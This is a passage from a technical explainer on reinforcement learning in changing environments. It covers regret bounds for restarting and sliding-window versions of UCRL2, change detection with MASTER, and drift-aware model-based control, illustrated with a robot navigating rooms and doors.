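| 100 | 800 | 100,000 |
| 2,500 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 40,000 | 320,000 | 5,000 |

The costs are equal at M = (T/ℓ)^(2/3), where each is ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

This calculation leaves out the factor DS√A in UCRL2's regret, which increases the regret from relearning. A learner that accounts for this factor restarts less often, and the factor in the bound falls to (DS√A)^(2/3). Cheung and colleagues attribute a bound of this form to Gajane and colleagues (2018). For the robot in the ten rooms, with S = A = 10 and D = 20, the factor falls from 632 to 74.

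With δ = 0.05 and ℓ = 8, the bound of Jaksch and colleagues exceeds the trivial limit T until about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ steps, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁰ steps for a fixed environment. At one action per second, that is about five billion years instead of 380. Most of the increase comes from the restarts rather than the changes. Even in an environment that never changes, a learner that restarts on the schedule for ℓ = 1 needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ steps before its bound falls below T.

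Restarting also makes the robot repeat old failures. After each restart, the corridor with a reward of 0.2 looks promising again, and the robot typically loses 9 over about 30 trips before rejecting it. Over 400 restarts these losses add up to 3,600, whereas a robot that kept its data would lose at most about 35.

### A window that makes the doors look locked

Cheung and colleagues show that UCRL2 can fail badly when it uses a sliding window, meaning only the last W steps of data. Such a window seems natural under drift, because there may be no periods in which the environment stays constant.

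Suppose a red door and a blue door connect two rooms, and a caretaker always keeps exactly one of them locked. The robot can cross in one step at any time, so the diameter is 1. The window is 400 steps long, and the caretaker switches which door is locked every 100 steps.

1. In steps 1 to 100, the red door is locked and the robot, in the first room, keeps trying it.
2. At step 101 the red door opens and the robot gets through. In the second room it tries the blue door, now locked, until step 200.
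3. In steps 201 to 300, the red door is locked again and the robot keeps trying it.
4. At step 301 it gets through, and in the first room it tries the blue door, which is locked until step 400.

In each room, the data now contain one success in 101 attempts at the red door and none in 99 at the blue door. The fitted model predicts that a crossing takes about 101 steps. It combines attempts at the red door from when it was locked with attempts at the blue door from when the blue door was locked.

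Optimism does not fix this, because every model in the ordinary confidence set has a diameter of at least order √(W/log W). With a window of four million steps and δ = 0.05, a crossing takes a million steps in the fitted model and still takes about 110 in the most favourable model in the set. In a fixed environment, the set contains the true model, which keeps the planner's journeys short, but here it contains neither of the two real environments. The regret bound is proportional to the diameter, so it grows with the window. The example needs an unlucky sequence of actions, so it shows that a window can fail in this way, but not how often.

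To prevent this, Cheung and colleagues add a constant η to the L1 limit on the transition probabilities. With η = 0.1, the planner can assume that each door opens at least 5% of the time, so a crossing in the optimistic model takes at most 20 steps on average, regardless of the window's length. Better algorithms for a fixed environment narrowed UCRL2's confidence intervals, but in a changing environment the confidence set has to be wider than the noise in the data requires.

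The proof considers two cases at the start of each phase. If the widened set contains the current transition probabilities, the planner's model has a moderate diameter and the usual argument applies. If it does not, the transitions must have changed by more than η within the window, and the budget B_p allows this only a limited number of times. A larger η makes the second case rarer but adds a loss of order Dη per step. With the best choice of W and η, the dynamic regret is at most of order

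D · (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4),

up to logarithms, where D is the largest diameter at any time. With S = A = 10, D = 20 and a total budget of 7, this falls below T after about 6 × 10¹⁰ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Choosing W and η requires knowing the budgets. A learner that doesn't know them can divide time into blocks and let a second algorithm pick W and η for each block, based on the rewards of earlier blocks. Cheung and colleagues prove that this method, called BORL, achieves the same regret rate as when the budgets are known.

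### Detecting a change

Wei and Luo report that restarting at fixed times, using windows of fixed length or discounting old data at a fixed rate gives regret rates of L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) at best. Their algorithm MASTER restarts when it detects a change, and it reaches the best possible rate without knowing L or Δ. It works with many optimistic algorithms, including LSVI-UCB.

MASTER starts copies of the optimistic algorithm at random times, some for short runs and some for long ones, and always follows the shortest copy scheduled at that moment. It restarts everything if one of two tests fails:

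- The rewards fall well below the optimistic values. The environment has probably become worse, as when the caretaker began locking the short corridor.
- A copy finishes with an average reward well above an optimistic value computed earlier. The environment has probably become better.

The short copies make the second test possible because each one starts with no old data. A new copy therefore tries the rejected corridor again and can detect that it now gives a reward of 0.9.

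In environments that never reset, MASTER reaches the best rate only if the learner knows an upper limit on the diameter or knows L and Δ. Otherwise, its regret has an extra term of order T^(3/4).

The tests are also too cautious to be useful in practice. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculate that the threshold of the test for improvements is at least

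54 · (log₂ T + 1) · ln(T/δ) / √T.

For a million steps, the detection threshold is more than 15, but two average rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. Neither test can detect a change in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, or 143 billion for a choice between two actions with the settings Wei and Luo propose. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret bound exceeds the trivial limit up to about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

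In simulations with a single state and occasional jumps in reward, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that learners that used standard statistical tests to detect sudden changes consistently outperformed MASTER. These simulations do not show how such tests perform when actions also affect the next state.

### Drifting dynamics in continuous control

A robot's dynamics change as its motors wear out or its load changes. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (April 2026), Iten, Lee and colleagues present what they believe are the first dynamic regret bounds for nonlinear systems with continuous states and actions. Their algorithms are versions of SOMBRL, the method that follows the average prediction and adds a bonus for uncertainty. R-OMBRL deletes its data every p episodes, and SW-OMBRL keeps only the data from the last p episodes.

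The theorem makes the same assumptions as SOMBRL, including the bound B on the norm of the dynamics under the kernel, except that the dynamics can change between episodes. The sizes of these changes, measured in the same norm, add up to at most a budget P.

Because a Gaussian process's σ ignores the observed values, it stays small even if recent observations contradict older ones. Iten and colleagues add a term for drift to the error bar:

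|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β · σ(s, a) + ξ · (total change since the oldest episode in the data).

The factor ξ grows with the amount of data. With 20 episodes, an information gain γ of 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ξ is about 2,800, so a change with a norm of 0.001 widens the error bar by 2.8.

The planner can ignore this term because it changes the bound on every policy's value by the same amount and so does not affect which policy looks best. Unlike Cheung and colleagues, Iten and colleagues therefore do not need a larger bonus for drift. The drift appears only in the regret bound, which is of order

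K · √(γ³/p) + γ · p^(3/2) · P,

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the episode length. The first term is the cost of having little data, and the second is the cost of having outdated data. If the learner never deletes anything, p = K and the second term grows like K^(3/2), so the bound is useless after any change at all.

With p proportional to γ^(1/4)·√K, the bound becomes γ^(11/8)·(1 + P)·K^(3/4). Ignoring γ, this is sublinear only if P grows more slowly than K^(1/4). A learner that knew P could balance the two terms by setting p to about √(K/P). This gives K^(3/4)·P^(1/4), the same dependence on time and change as the bound of Cheung and colleagues.

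The constants make the theorem uninformative for real robots. Consider a case with H = 20, B = 1, rewards of up to 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and γ = 10. Even if the unstated constant is 1, the first term alone exceeds the trivial limit HK unless the learner keeps about 7 × 10¹⁰ episodes of data. The learners in the main neural network simulations kept between 20 and 1,200 episodes.

The experiments are more encouraging. On a simulated pendulum with a Gaussian process model, the maximum torque was halved from the tenth episode on. SOMBRL's regret then grew linearly, while both new methods adapted. In further experiments with ensembles of five networks, the motors of eight simulated systems, including a humanoid, gradually weakened. All the methods did about equally well before the change, and the two that deleted data had much less regret afterwards, averaged over five seeds.

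These learners also moved their networks' weights 20% of the way towards new random values at set intervals. Larger steps hurt performance, especially for the policy network. The team tuned p for each system and measured regret against policies that a separate algorithm learned for fixed motor strengths.

A real model car had to learn to drift into a parking space. After episode 14, its maximum throttle fell to a quarter of the initial value within three episodes, so it had to park without drifting. R-OMBRL learned to do this by episode 30, while SOMBRL failed. But R-OMBRL deleted its data every 15 episodes, so the deletion almost coincided with the change. The test shows that deleting outdated data helps, but not that the learner can choose when to delete it. Iten and colleagues leave adaptive deletion, abrupt or cyclic changes, and systems without resets to future work.

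### When change never stops

In all these experiments, the motors weakened towards a fixed limit, so the total change was bounded. If the environment instead changes by an average of v per round forever, the budget is Δ = vT and the best possible rate becomes

(vT)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) = v^(1/3) · T.

If the environment changes by a fixed amount each round, regret is linear in T. Ignoring constants, the regret per round is the cube root of the change per round, so a change of 0.000001 gives a regret of 0.01 per round, and a change of 0.001 gives 0.1. Halving the regret per round requires the environment to change eight times more slowly.

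More experience does not help, because the best amount of data to use stays fixed at the M calculated earlier, M = (T/Δ)^(2/3) = v^(−2/3), which is 10,000 rounds for v = 0.000001. Older data is too outdated to improve the estimates, so the errors never shrink below about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Similarly, if the environment jumps every 10,000 rounds, √(LT) gives a loss of 0.01 per round. Gerogiannis and colleagues note that sublinear regret requires either drift that fades quickly enough or jumps that become rarer over time.

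The number of bad episodes then grows in proportion to K. If the average loss is 0.01 and no episode can lose more than 1, at least one episode in 200 must lose more than 0.005. No finite PAC bound can therefore hold for ε below 0.005.

These rates apply to the worst case, in which the learner cannot predict the changes. If the caretaker locks the door every afternoon, an engineer can add the time of day to the robot's state, which makes the environment stationary again. Changes that respond to the learner can be worse than drift. Jaksch and colleagues cite a proof that an opponent who chooses the rewards after watching the learner can force linear regret, even when regret is measured against the best single policy.
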